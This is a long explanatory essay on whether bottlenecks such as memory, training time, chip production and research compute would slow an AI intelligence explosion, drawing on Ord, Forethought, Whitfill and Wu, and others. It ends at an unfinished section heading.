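Processors keep recently used data in a *cache*, a small, fast memory close to the circuits that do the arithmetic. Wulf and McKee assumed that the cache would hold the data for 99 percent of requests and that the other 1 percent would have to wait for DRAM. As the processor got faster, each wait would take more cycles (ticks of the processor's clock). They calculated that the average request would take 1.5 cycles in 2000, 8 in 2005 and 99 in 2010. About one instruction in five uses memory, so once the average request took more than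 five cycles, a faster processor would bring no gain. They expected to hit this "wall" in less than ten years.

They also wrote that their prediction was "probably wrong too", because every earlier forecast of this kind had failed when some unstated assumption turned out to be false. Patterson (2004), in *Why Latency Lags Bandwidth, and What it Means to Computing*, collected the figures for roughly the preceding twenty years:

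| What improved | Factor |
|---|---|
| Instructions a processor could execute per second | 2,250 |
| Data that memory could deliver per second (bandwidth) | 120 |
| Speed of memory's response to a single request (latency) | 4 |

John Hennessy and David Patterson's textbook *Computer Architecture* estimates that computer performance on standard test programs grew by about 52 percent a year between 1986 and 2003, a total increase of more than a thousandfold. If the weakest part had limited the rate of improvement, computers would have become only four times faster over that period.

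Engineers managed this mostly by working around slow memory. They built larger caches, kept extra copies of data and designed processors to predict which data they would need next and fetch it early. Each technique uses a plentiful resource to make up for a scarce one. Intel's Itanium 2 processor used about 85 percent of its transistors for caches, according to Patterson.

*The Memory Wall Fallacy*, by Anton Ertl of TU Wien, points out that Wulf and McKee wrongly assumed a fixed share of requests would miss the cache. That share depends on the program and on the design of the cache. Processors began to fetch data in larger blocks, from 16 bytes at a time in Intel's 486 to 128 in the Pentium 4, and programmers rearranged calculations to reuse data while it was still in the cache. Only some programs hit the memory wall. From about 2004, heat became another bottleneck and kept designers from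 raising clock speeds much further, which helped make the memory bottleneck less severe.

AI has made memory a serious constraint again. *AI and Memory Wall* (Gholami, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reports that over 20 years the peak computing speed of server hardware rose 60,000-fold, while memory bandwidth rose 100-fold and the bandwidth of connections between chips rose 30-fold. When a language model writes a reply for a single user, the chip must read the model's weights from memory again for every token (a word or piece of a word), and it does little arithmetic with each weight. In the paper's tests, GPT-2 took much longer than BERT-Base, an older type of language model, though both needed about the same amount of arithmetic.

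Developers can work around this limit too. Recomputing intermediate results during training instead of storing them cuts memory use up to fivefold but takes 20 percent more computing. Storing a finished model's weights as 4-bit numbers makes it up to eight times smaller with little loss of accuracy. Gholami and colleagues report that going below 4 bits is much harder, so that gain won't repeat many times.

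*AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that computing speed rose about sevenfold from Nvidia's A100 chip to its B200, released about four years later, while memory bandwidth rose fourfold. At the 20-year rates, the gap between computing and memory would have widened about 3.5-fold in that time, but it widened only 1.75-fold. Two chips are too few to establish a trend, but this is what we'd expect if designers put more effort into memory because it was the bottleneck.

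Memory never caught up, but its bandwidth has grown by about 26 percent a year, so even a system limited entirely by that bandwidth would have doubled in speed every three years.

### Electric motors in steam-age factories

Factory electrification took much longer. The economic historian Paul David used its history in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) to explain why computers had done so little for productivity by then. Thomas Edison opened his first central power stations in the early 1880s. In 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories, and their share reached about half only around 1920.

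A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned long shafts under the ceiling, and belts carried the motion down to each machine. Many owners who bought an electric motor used it to turn the same shafts. They saved some fuel, but the rest of the factory was still designed for a steam engine. Machines had to stand where the shafts could drive them, the building had to be strong enough to support the shafts, and a fault in one shaft could stop a whole floor.

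The large gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor. Factories no longer needed the shafts, so owners could use lighter, single-storey buildings, arrange machines in the order of the work, and stop one machine without stopping the rest. In Simon's terms, the factory became more nearly decomposable. David found that manufacturing productivity grew about 5 percentage points a year faster in the 1920s than in the decade before, and he linked about half of the increase to the spread of electric motors.

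It took forty years partly because owners had little reason to demolish factories whose steam plants had decades of life left, and the new layout spread mainly as firms built new plants. Electricity also had to become cheaper, and architects and engineers had to learn how to design for it. Chollet's comparison with a factory line fits the first twenty years quite well, but by the 1920s people had rebuilt the rest of the factory around the improved part.

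People tend to write about obstacles that someone overcame, so neither history is a random example. But a bottleneck can last because removing it isn't worth the cost. Airliners cruise no faster today than the Boeing 707 did in 1958, because drag rises steeply near the speed of sound. Concorde got past that limit in the 1970s, but it burned so much fuel per passenger that few airlines wanted it, and nothing replaced it.

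### Scientific significance and world output

Chollet and Yudkowsky both say the longer historical record supports them. Chollet (2012), in *The Singularity is not coming*, argued that science advances linearly even though the number of scientists has grown exponentially. He judged, for example, that physics made no more progress between 1940 and 1990 than in the fifty years before.

Chollet had no data, so he ran a simulation with 100 possible discoveries of random importance and difficulty. Researchers arrived one after another, and each picked the most valuable set they could manage with a fixed amount of effort. The first collected 801 points of impact on average, the second 310 and the third 246. Impact falls because the pool is finite, and Chollet noted that with unlimited discoveries progress would be proportional to effort. The simulation therefore shows what happens if a field runs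 out of discoveries, but it is not evidence that real fields run out of them.

His model of a self-improving AI has the same weakness. It assumes that each of the AI's discoveries is smaller than the last by a constant factor, and stagnation follows from that assumption. If every discovery is 10 percent smaller than the one before, for example, they never add up to more than ten times the first. Chollet told readers to treat the model as something they had read "on a random blog" and conceded that progress might look exponential at first.

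Chollet later added a note saying that a 2018 article by Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen now supplied the data. Collison and Nielsen asked scientists to compare Nobel-winning discoveries in their own fields, according to an extract in Marginal Revolution's *Science is getting less bang for its buck* (2018). Clancy writes in *Science is getting harder* that each respondent picked the more important of two discoveries, and each decade's score was the probability that a discovery from it would be picked. Chollet describes the result as flat across physics, biology and medicine.

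The score measures how a typical prize-winning discovery from one decade compares with those from other decades. Because Nobel committees give roughly the same number of prizes each year, the score can't show whether the number of major discoveries increased. It could show whether discoveries were becoming more important, but not by how much, since a slightly better discovery and one a thousand times better can both win every comparison. The series ends with the 1980s because only three discoveries made since 1990 had won a prize when the scores were calculated. Clancy reports that the share of awards going to work from the previous twenty years fell from about 90 percent before the 1970s to about 50 percent by 2015.

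Even so, the flat scores are some evidence for Chollet. If each scientist were as likely as ever to make a great discovery, the best work of a much larger profession should be more impressive than the best work of a small one. It apparently isn't. Bloom and colleagues likewise found that research effort has become less productive. Yudkowsky broadly accepts that recent science has progressed linearly, although he blames badly run institutions.

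Yudkowsky's evidence is the growth of world output, the inflation-adjusted value of everything people produce. Angus Maddison, an economic historian, estimated it at about $0.7 trillion in 1820, $2 trillion in 1900, $5.3 trillion in 1950 and $37 trillion in 2000, in 1990 dollars. Output grew by an average of 1.3 percent a year from 1820 to 1900, 2 percent from 1900 to 1950 and 3.9 percent from 1950 to 2000. Yudkowsky argues that every necessary input must have either kept up with this growth or been bypassed, or the economy would have "run out of wheat in 1200 CE".

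This refutes the claim that no complex real-world system grows exponentially. It doesn't show that improving one component would be enough, because people were improving thousands of components at once. Population growth also accounts for nearly half of the growth rate between 1950 and 2000. And the growth was too slow to call an explosion, since 3.9 percent a year means doubling every 18 years.

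The two series measure different things, so the disagreement is about which is the better guide to AI. Chollet chooses science, where he says "exponential friction" arises because researchers have to coordinate, newcomers have to absorb more and more knowledge, and the remaining experiments need more expensive equipment. Yudkowsky answers that each generation of people has to learn everything from scratch, whereas an AI system's knowledge can be copied. That is a good reply to the point about newcomers, and perhaps to the one about coordination, but it doesn't address the cost of equipment.

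Chollet also suggested that science progresses linearly partly because society expects it to. If people invest less and progress slows, easier discoveries become available and someone makes them. If so, the steady pace of past progress partly reflects how much effort people have chosen to spend, and it would be a poor guide to what happens if AI makes research far cheaper.

### Are the frictions structural?

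*Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement*, a 2026 post on the blog technologik, makes a more careful version of the bottleneck argument. It accepts that AI already speeds up AI development and will probably do so more, but argues that the remaining bottlenecks are "structural, not incidental", so faster model improvement alone will not remove them. Training is enormously expensive, and developers eventually have to earn the money back by selling something useful. When AI has automated 95 percent of a process, the other 5 percent, such as judgement or bureaucracy, can limit the speed of the whole process. Current methods may also run into diminishing returns before humans or AI invent new ones.

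This claim is narrower than Chollet's. technologik expects rapid progress in models and possibly very high economic growth, and doubts only that growth in the wider economy will become faster than exponential this decade. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* is more skeptical about the models themselves and predicts that friction will make their progress look more linear than exponential in hindsight.

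One objection is that solving some bottlenecks frees people and money to work on the rest. If nine parts of the ten-part system had plenty of spare capacity, the engineers could spend every step on the tenth, and the whole would grow by 20 percent a step instead of 1.8 percent. This works only for bottlenecks that extra effort can relieve. More staff can get through a backlog of permit applications, but they can't shorten a trial designed to measure how patients are doing after five years. Calling a friction structural ought to mean that extra effort can't relieve it, but the essay's examples seem to include both kinds.

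A second objection is that people who predict an intelligence explosion have taken friction into account. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers, among other possibilities, that AI will need millions of recorded examples of every job, which could take years or decades to collect. Its author looked for data bottlenecks strong enough to prevent acceleration and doubts that any are, but expects them to slow it down. This judgement covers only one type of input, and others could reasonably weigh the same bottlenecks differently. But technologik does not estimate how quickly any of its frictions might ease, and the size of the effect depends on that.

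The historical example in technologik can support either side. In the 1990s, Indian drug companies avoided the costly Western route by inventing much cheaper ways to manufacture medicines, and technologik suggests that AI might get around human bottlenecks in a similar way. It adds that the companies needed years of trial and error and dealings with regulators before they changed the industry.

A bottleneck that never eases may still allow a large change. By Amdahl's law, if the last 5 percent of the work of developing new models always took as long as it does now, automating the rest could make development up to 20 times faster.

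## How long each round of improvement takes

Equations for self-improvement usually treat it as continuous, as though a better algorithm immediately made the AI system that found it a better researcher. In practice, somebody has to build the improvement into a new system, then test and deploy that system, before it can help find the next improvement. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University, calls the time for one full round the *generation time*. He borrowed the term from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions.

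When a microphone picks up sound from its own loudspeaker, the noise also grows in rounds. If the two are 30 metres apart, each round lasts about a tenth of a second, short enough for a continuous equation to describe its growth well. Rounds of AI development can last for months, so such an equation describes their progress less well.

Delay can slow growth even when the feedback is strong. Suppose a round takes six months, three for research and three for training and testing the new system. Even if the researchers could think infinitely fast, each round would still take three months, so by Amdahl's law the pace could at most double.

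### Two conditions for infinite growth

Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, described a loop with shrinking rounds in 1985. In his example, AI systems do the work of making computers faster, and the first doubling of speed takes two years. The same AI systems then run twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year, the third half a year and the fourth three months. However many doublings there are, the times never add up to more than four years:

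2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4

Computing speed therefore becomes infinite after four years. Ord proves that capability in a loop with separate rounds can go to infinity in finite time only if it meets two conditions:

1. Generation times shrink so fast that infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time. Ord calls this the *Zeno condition*, after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes involve infinitely many steps.
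2. The gains do not shrink so fast that their total stays below some limit. He calls this the *boundlessness condition*.

Gains can grow without limit by a fixed date only if the rounds shorten quickly enough for infinitely many to finish by then. Rounds lasting a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter of a year and so on don't shorten quickly enough. The first million take about 14 years, but infinitely many would take forever. The gains must also have an unlimited total, which is easier to achieve because adding the same amount in every round is enough. Even shrinking gains of 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on have an unlimited total, though gains of 1, ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on never add up to more than 2.

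If every round of improvement takes the same amount of time, capability cannot become infinite by any given date, however large the gain from each round. Suppose a company releases one new system a year, and the first release multiplies capability by 2, the next by 4, the next by 16, and so on. The average doubling time falls from a year to six months, then to three, and keeps falling towards zero. But only finitely many releases happen before any given date, so capability is always finite. Ord therefore warns against using doubling times to judge whether growth will reach infinity in a finite time.

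In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result for a continuous model in which AI research depends on the system as it was a fixed time earlier. A fixed delay, however short, prevents infinite growth in finite time. Their proof does not cover a system that also has some instantaneous feedback.

### Growth with a minimum generation time

Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Each kind of improvement probably has some minimum time, even if AI can greatly shorten the current time.

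Suppose each round improves capability by 10 percent. Two rounds a year give annual growth of 21 percent, and twelve rounds give about 214 percent. In the table below, AI shortens the rounds over the first few years until they reach a minimum of one month.

| Year | Rounds in the year | Growth in the year | Capability at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 21% | 1.2 |
| 2 | 4 | 46% | 1.8 |
| 3 | 8 | 114% | 3.8 |
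| 4 | 12 | 214% | 12 |
| 5 | 12 | 214% | 37 |
| 6 | 12 | 214% | 117 |

Growth accelerates until the fourth year and is exponential from then on. Ord sketches a full explosion in four phases:

1. People do the research, and capability grows exponentially at a human pace.
2. AI takes over more of the work and the rounds get shorter, so growth is faster than exponential.
3. The rounds reach their minimum length, and growth is exponential again at a much higher rate.
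4. Capability approaches a ceiling and levels off.

Chollet's accelerating device is a good analogy for the third phase. But an AI system still improves when its rounds of improvement can't get any shorter, just as a device at top speed still covers distance.

Growth can still become extremely fast if each doubling has a minimum duration. If no doubling in Solomonoff's example can take less than a month, the first five take a total of 46.5 months and make computers 32 times faster. After that, their speed doubles every month, increasing 4,096-fold each year. But like Bostrom's equation, the example leaves out the growing effort that better chips have required.

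The third phase is exponential only if each round adds the same percentage. Ord finds this plausible but does not claim to have shown it. If each round added the same amount, growth would become linear. If the percentage kept rising, the growth rate would keep rising even if every round took the same time.

### The cost of a three-month delay

Li and colleagues work through an example with an exponent of about 1.39 in the power-law growth equation, which is strong enough to produce an explosion. Capability starts by growing at about 15 percent a month. In one version, each improvement helps research immediately. In the other, it takes three months to reach the AI systems doing the research. Solving their equations for both versions gives these times:

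| Capability compared with the start | Months without a delay | Months with a three-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 9.9 | 16 |
| 1,000 times | 15.5 | 33 |
| 1 million times | 16.6 | 43 |
| Infinite | 16.7 | never |

The delay makes only a moderate difference at first, because three months is a small part of the time needed for the first tenfold gain. Its effect grows as progress speeds up, because later gains would take less than three months without it. Growth still accelerates, with the first thousandfold gain taking 33 months and the second about 10. Li and colleagues present their numbers as illustrations, not forecasts.

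Chance also affects the timing. In a version of Li and colleagues' model without a delay, improvements arrive at random. If each one adds 1 percent, capability becomes infinite between 15.5 and 17.9 months in nine cases out of ten. If each one doubles capability and the average feedback stays the same, the range widens to between 9.7 and 31.9 months. The timing is therefore much harder to predict when improvements are few and large than when they are many and small.

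Assuming a fixed delay may be too pessimistic, because developers can use better algorithms to shorten it, as Tom Davidson argued in Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). An algorithm that halves the computing power needed for training can produce a better model in the same time, or an equally good one in half the time. Davidson roughly estimated that after AI had taken over AI research, software would have to double in efficiency about five times before the pace of progress doubled. To halve the training time as well, developers would have to use a sixth doubling to make training faster. Progress would still accelerate, but the acceleration would take about 20 percent longer.

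Retraining slows progress more if AI takes over research suddenly, before developers have shortened their training runs. Davidson also simulated a case in which software progress is already about ten times faster than it was in 2025 but a training run still takes 100 days. In one version, software becomes infinitely efficient after 5 months without retraining and after 16 months with it. If the first run takes 30 days instead of 100, the time with retraining falls to 10 months. These figures come from a simple spreadsheet in what he called a rough research note.

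Davidson's models reach infinity because they let training times shrink without limit. In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) also consider AI systems that repeatedly shorten their own training, and conclude that there may be ways around the delay from training. Ord agrees that this could speed up progress for a while but expects training times to reach a minimum. The two sides disagree less than their equations suggest, since neither thinks developers could keep making such improvements forever.

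### From seconds to decades

AI development consists of many loops, and a round of improvement takes much longer in some than in others. The quickest loops change only the software around a model, such as its instructions and tools. Post-training, in which developers train an existing model further, takes longer. Building a new model from scratch takes longer still, and the training run alone can last three months or more, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026).

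| What changes | Rough length of a round |
|---|---|
| Software around a model | Seconds |
| Post-training | A day to several months |
| A model trained from scratch | Three months or more |
| Chip design and manufacture | Many months |
| A drug in its last stage of clinical trials | One to four years |
| A new chip factory | Several years |
| A successor to today's most advanced chip-printing method | Decades |

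These loops run at the same time, so AI doesn't have to wait for a new factory before improving a model's tools. But the fastest loops may soon run out of improvements. A model that keeps rewriting the software around itself is still the same model, and Ord doubts it could get very far. A developer could make rapid progress this way for a few weeks and then have to wait for a better model.

### Widening the loop

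If AI improves only algorithms, the supply of chips stays outside the loop and may become the bottleneck. AI can bring that bottleneck inside by helping to make chips as well, but then each round takes longer. Davidson, Rose Hadshar and Will MacAskill describe three loops in Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025):

- In the *software loop*, AI improves algorithms, training data and other software while using the existing chips.
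- In the *chip technology loop*, AI also does the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia and the chip manufacturer TSMC.
- In the *chip production loop*, AI and robots mine the materials, build the factories and run them.

They expect AI to take over these loops in that order, because software work is entirely digital and AI companies have plenty of data on how they do that work. Adding one loop at a time gives three possible types of intelligence explosion. The table shows their estimates of how likely each is to accelerate and how far it could raise *effective compute*, which is computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency.

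| Type of explosion | Loops involved | Slowest step | Chance of acceleration | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Software | Training a model (months) | 50% | Trillionfold (10¹²) |
| AI-technology | Software and chip technology | Making new chips (many months) | 75% | 10¹⁸ |
| Full-stack | All three | Building factories (years) | 90% | 10²³ |

They call these numbers very rough, and the probabilities don't account for human obstacles such as regulation. The pattern is more informative than any single figure. As the loop includes more of its surroundings, it becomes more likely to accelerate and has more room to grow, but each round takes longer.

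The argument about chip production is that if twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and factories, production can grow exponentially without new inventions, and even slightly better robots would speed up that growth. This assumes that land, energy and raw materials don't become harder to obtain, or that new technology makes up for it, as it generally has in the past. Even then, growth could begin slowly. If robots needed three years to double the number of factories, output would grow by 26 percent a year.

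This largely answers Chollet's claim that the environment holds the brain back, because in a full-stack explosion AI improves much of that environment too. Chollet could reply that people would then see decades of industrial expansion, not a sudden takeoff, and Forethought takes that possibility seriously. In its "gradual" scenario, the two faster loops are too weak to accelerate, so progress starts at about its 2020–2024 pace and chip production later speeds it up. In a "bumpy" scenario, software improves about a thousandfold and then slows down, and hardware progress follows later. In a "rapid" scenario, software improves at least a millionfold within months, and the resulting AI is so capable that it shortens the time needed to make chips and factories.

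The rapid scenario therefore depends on better software making construction much faster. Nobody has shown that it would, although there is probably some time to save. Factory projects are slowed by design work, permit applications and poor scheduling, as well as by waiting for concrete to set.

Whether a minimum training time matters depends partly on how much software can improve, which Forethought estimates at about a trillionfold. On Davidson's figures, software has to double in efficiency about six times for each halving of training time. Shortening a three-month run to a week would then take about 22 doublings, or a gain of several million times. Shortening it to a day would take about 39 doublings, or a gain of roughly half a trillion times, which is close to the estimated limit. So if a run can't get shorter than a week, the rounds would stop getting shorter while software still had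 a great deal of room to improve, but if it can get as short as a day, software might reach its limits first. Both estimates are uncertain enough to change this result.

### How far AI could shorten the rounds

Developers can put off the slowest step, training a new model, by repeatedly improving an existing one through post-training. Forethought cites estimates by the research organisation Epoch AI that some post-training techniques are equivalent to a 5- to 30-fold increase in effective compute. Chan and colleagues accept that post-training could get around long training runs but say it is unclear how far this can go. They also say that nobody has direct evidence on how much slow processes limit AI progress overall.

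Developers could also shorten training by splitting the work among more chips, but only up to a point, because training is a sequence of small adjustments to the model and each one starts from the result of the last. More chips can process more examples before each adjustment, but beyond some number of examples the adjustment hardly gets any better. In estimating a 20 percent slowdown, Davidson assumed that chips can share the work well enough, and he warned that retraining could slow progress much more if they can't.

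Parallel experiments have a similar limit. Suppose twelve teams each find a different 10 percent improvement in the same month. If the improvements work well together, the system gains 214 percent, as much as it would from twelve rounds in a row. But if all twelve teams found different ways to remove the same inefficiency, the gain may still be only 10 percent. The teams also didn't learn from each other's results, as they would have if the experiments had run in sequence.

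Vaccine development shows how much parallel work can achieve outside computing. Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine within days of receiving the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but American regulators did not authorise it until December. Testing took up almost all of that time, so designing the vaccine faster would have made little difference. The delay was still years shorter than usual, partly because Moderna planned later trials before the earlier ones had finished and enrolled about 30,000 people in the largest. With so many volunteers and the virus spreading widely, enough people in the trial caught it within months to show that the vaccine worked. Extra volunteers could not speed up the study of long-term protection in the same way.

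Simulation can remove the wait where the simulator is accurate, as it was for AlphaGo Zero. Engineers likewise test chip designs in software before they pay to manufacture them. Simulators are less useful for questions nobody has answered yet, because people have to know how something behaves before they can simulate it. Smaller experiments can also save time if their results hold at full scale.

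Checking takes time even in mathematics, where AI can work without physical experiments. Li and colleagues report that on 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an internal model, many of them with proofs that a computer can check. A day later it withdrew three after a sign error was found. Three manuscripts is a small share and a day is a short delay, but the next round can safely build on a result only after somebody has checked it.

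Chan and colleagues point out that AI research is unusual because AI agents can quickly test whether a change speeds up their own progress. In biology, they may have to rely on slower, less reliable or more expensive feedback. AI could therefore go through many rounds of improving its own algorithms before a single clinical trial finishes.

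## Which inputs limit AI research when AI does the thinking

AI could improve one component of AI research, cognitive labour, which means having ideas, writing code and interpreting results. This labour is useful only in combination with computing power, data and, for now, the judgement of human researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI systems match expert researchers at roughly today's running costs, a single leading developer could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, whereas such companies now employ thousands. By Chollet's reasoning, one of the other inputs would soon limit how much this new workforce could do.

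The leading candidate is *research compute*, the computing power a developer spends on experiments rather than on final training runs or serving users. It matters most for a *software-only intelligence explosion*, which has to run on existing chips.

### More researchers on the same chips

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, adapted the standard economic model of research to this case:

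Rate at which algorithms improve = θ × *A*^φ × *F*^λ

Here *A* is algorithmic efficiency, θ is a constant, and φ measures how past discoveries affect present research, as in Jones's model. *F* is research effort, which combines labour and research compute in the CES formula, where σ is the elasticity of substitution between them. The exponent λ is at most 1 and is lower when researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's work.

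Whitfill and Wu then suppose that an AI system can fully replace a human researcher. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many copies of it, so the supply of AI labour grows in proportion to *A*. Research compute stays fixed. The table shows when growth becomes explosive, where γ is the weight of compute in the formula. The last column gives an invented example with φ = 0.4, λ = 0.8 and γ = 0.5.

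| σ between labour and research compute | Condition for an explosion | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | φ > 1 | 0.4, so growth slows |
| Exactly 1 | φ + (1 − γ) × λ > 1 | 0.8, so growth slows |
| Above 1 | φ + λ > 1 | 1.2, so growth explodes |

When σ is above 1, research effort eventually grows in proportion to the number of AI researchers, and the feedback through labour has its full strength, λ. When σ is 1, the fixed supply of compute weakens this feedback but doesn't eliminate it. When σ is below 1, research effort approaches a ceiling, and beyond some point more AI researchers add almost nothing. An explosion would then require φ to exceed 1, in which case a fixed team of humans could have set one off without AI. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible, and evidence that research gets harder in many fields supports their view.

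This makes an endless explosion very unlikely if labour and compute are complements, though an elasticity of substitution (σ) just below 1 would still allow a large temporary acceleration.

The condition that applies when σ is above 1, that φ + λ exceeds 1, may well hold. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill that put λ/(1 − φ) between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research, and any value above 1 meets the condition. Chan and colleagues calculate that AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation if the ratio stayed in that range and no other bottleneck appeared. The model's forecast therefore depends heavily on whether σ is above 1.

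### Why the estimates of σ disagree

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how much more compute per researcher AI companies bought as compute became cheaper relative to wages. They used 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

The estimated elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers (σ) is 2.58 when compute is counted as the raw number of calculations. At that value, halving the price of compute relative to wages would lead a laboratory to use about six times as much compute per researcher, so a software-only explosion looks possible.

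They then measured compute by how many near-frontier experiments it could support, meaning experiments about as large as a laboratory's biggest training runs. That number is the laboratory's research compute divided by its training compute, times a factor *x* for how well small experiments predict large ones. If experiments at a thousandth of full size are good enough, *x* is 1,000. This version gave a σ of −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

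A hypothetical example shows how the same purchases can support both results. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages while the largest training runs become 100 times larger. A near-frontier experiment then costs ten times more relative to wages. Suppose also that laboratories spend a rising share of their budgets on compute, as they did in the data. If we count calculations, the price of compute has fallen, so the rising share suggests that compute is a good substitute for researchers' work. But the price per experiment has risen, and by that measure the same spending suggests that laboratories can't do without compute.

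The data can't settle which unit is right, and they have serious weaknesses:

- Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute in most years. They took a press report that OpenAI's spending on research compute was a third of its spending on training compute in 2024 and applied that ratio to every laboratory and year.
- Their headcounts include operations and product staff as well as researchers.
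- Reliable wage figures came only from the accounts of DeepMind and, for three years, OpenAI. They filled in the rest from sources such as job advertisements and salary websites.
- They had to guess which chips each laboratory was using.

The first weakness is the most serious. If research compute is always a third of training compute, the number of near-frontier experiments changes only through *x*. The second regression already adjusts for training compute, so it can detect only whether headcount moved with prices. It contains no independent information about how many experiments anyone ran. The ratio may also be wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate by Epoch AI that final training runs took only about 10 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. The other 90 percent went to experiments and other runs that did not feed directly into a public product.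 An error in the ratio would distort the estimates of σ if it changed over time, but not if it stayed the same every year.

Whitfill and Wu also ran the estimates using only DeepMind, where the wage data are best, and got 2.30 and −0.01. Using only the years from 2020, they got 1.49 and −0.77. When they calculated the price of compute differently, the first estimate fell to 0.89. They describe all these results as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is on the other side of the threshold in their model. The raw-compute estimates alone are therefore compatible with two of the three conditions in the table.

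### How much researchers can learn from an experiment

Before anyone had estimated σ for AI research, skeptics used values from other industries. Epoch AI cited a value of about 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson calculated how fast AI software could improve at such values if labour became unlimited, giving labour and compute equal weight. The table also gives the result for a thousandfold increase in labour.

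| σ | Speed-up from 1,000 times the labour | Speed-up from unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 5 | 6 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 32 |
| 0.91 | 18 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 32 | no ceiling |

Davidson argues that the low rows can't be right. At a σ of 0.71, trillions of superintelligent researchers could speed up progress only sixfold. After talking to AI researchers about what they could do with unlimited labour, he finds any ceiling below a tenfold speedup implausible. They could, for example, optimise every piece of code, plan each experiment more carefully and stop unpromising ones early. A washing machine factory has few comparable opportunities, so estimates from manufacturing may overstate the bottleneck. But this is a judgement about a situation nobody has seen, and he grants that a skeptic could accept a low ceiling.

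Yudkowsky's guesses in the reply that MIRI published imply a much higher ceiling, though he had no data behind them. He conceded that thousandfold faster researchers might speed up progress only 50-fold, and he put the limit for thousandfold faster computers at fivefold. If doubling both inputs doubles progress, these figures fit a σ of about 0.88, with labour weighted twice as heavily as compute. Labour and compute would then be complements, and unlimited labour could raise progress to at most roughly 4,000 times today's pace.

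Davidson also objects that economists' estimates measure the effect of more workers, not of cleverer or faster ones. In a survey he cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster AI progress would be if everyone at a company were as good as its best employee rather than its median one. Their median answer was six times faster. But better researchers don't by themselves raise the ceiling. In the CES formula, a researcher who is six times better counts as six researchers, and adding researchers doesn't change the limit. The ceiling rises only if better researchers learn more from each unit of compute, which in Whitfill and Wu's terms means increasing *x*.

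His strongest argument is that laboratories need experiments rather than compute as such, and better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment takes. If algorithms become twice as efficient, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability with the same compute. Labour and experiments then grow together, so neither limits the other, and the condition for an explosion becomes φ + λ > 1 for any value of σ.

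Better algorithms let researchers run more useful experiments with the same compute only if tests on models of a fixed capability remain informative. A skeptic can answer that researchers need to test ideas on models near the size of the latest ones. Better algorithms raise the effective compute for experiments and for the final training run equally, so the number of these near-frontier experiments stays the same. Davidson replies that this number has fallen over the past decade, because the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, and yet algorithms kept improving. If near-frontier experiments were essential, progress should have slowed.

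The reply rules out the extreme version, in which σ is zero and nothing can make up for a lost experiment. It does not rule out a milder version, because laboratories also hired many more researchers during that decade and may have got better at learning from small tests. Josephson's team at the University of Chicago's XLab found some support for the skeptic. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025), they report that the algorithmic improvements that help most at large scale are roughly the ones that take the most compute to find and validate. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed. Small tests may reveal little about much larger models, but researchers can already extrapolate from very small scales in some cases and might learn to do it better.

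Davidson's last argument is that AI can improve in several ways, and only one of them has to avoid the compute bottleneck. Developers could build better tools around a model or have it generate its own training data. However, these methods may not go far. Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR test in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their results levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per attempt. People kept finding improvements at an estimated $2,500 for each 1 percent of extra speed. The agents' results come from a single run in mid-2026, so they are weak evidence about later systems.

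Davidson thinks σ for AI research is probably between 0.83 and 1, and that compute is unlikely to block an explosion in its early stages. The table suggests that compute could still slow those stages noticeably, since a thousandfold increase in labour gives a 10-fold speed-up if σ is 0.83 and a 32-fold speed-up if σ is 1. He put the chance of software alone raising effective training compute at least 100,000-fold in under a year at 10 to 40 percent.

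Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, argue that both sides of the debate rely on weaker data and assumptions than most people realise. A laboratory could give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and compare their progress. As a cheaper substitute, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

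Doubling the number of researchers is probably too small a change to reveal σ. With equal weights, it raises output by 33 percent if σ is 0.5, 41 percent if it is 1, and 46 percent if it is 2, and no manager could reliably tell those results apart. Ten times as many researchers would raise output 1.8-fold, 3.2-fold or 4.3-fold, respectively, so an experiment on that scale would have a much better chance of showing which value is right.

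### Algorithms that work only at large scale

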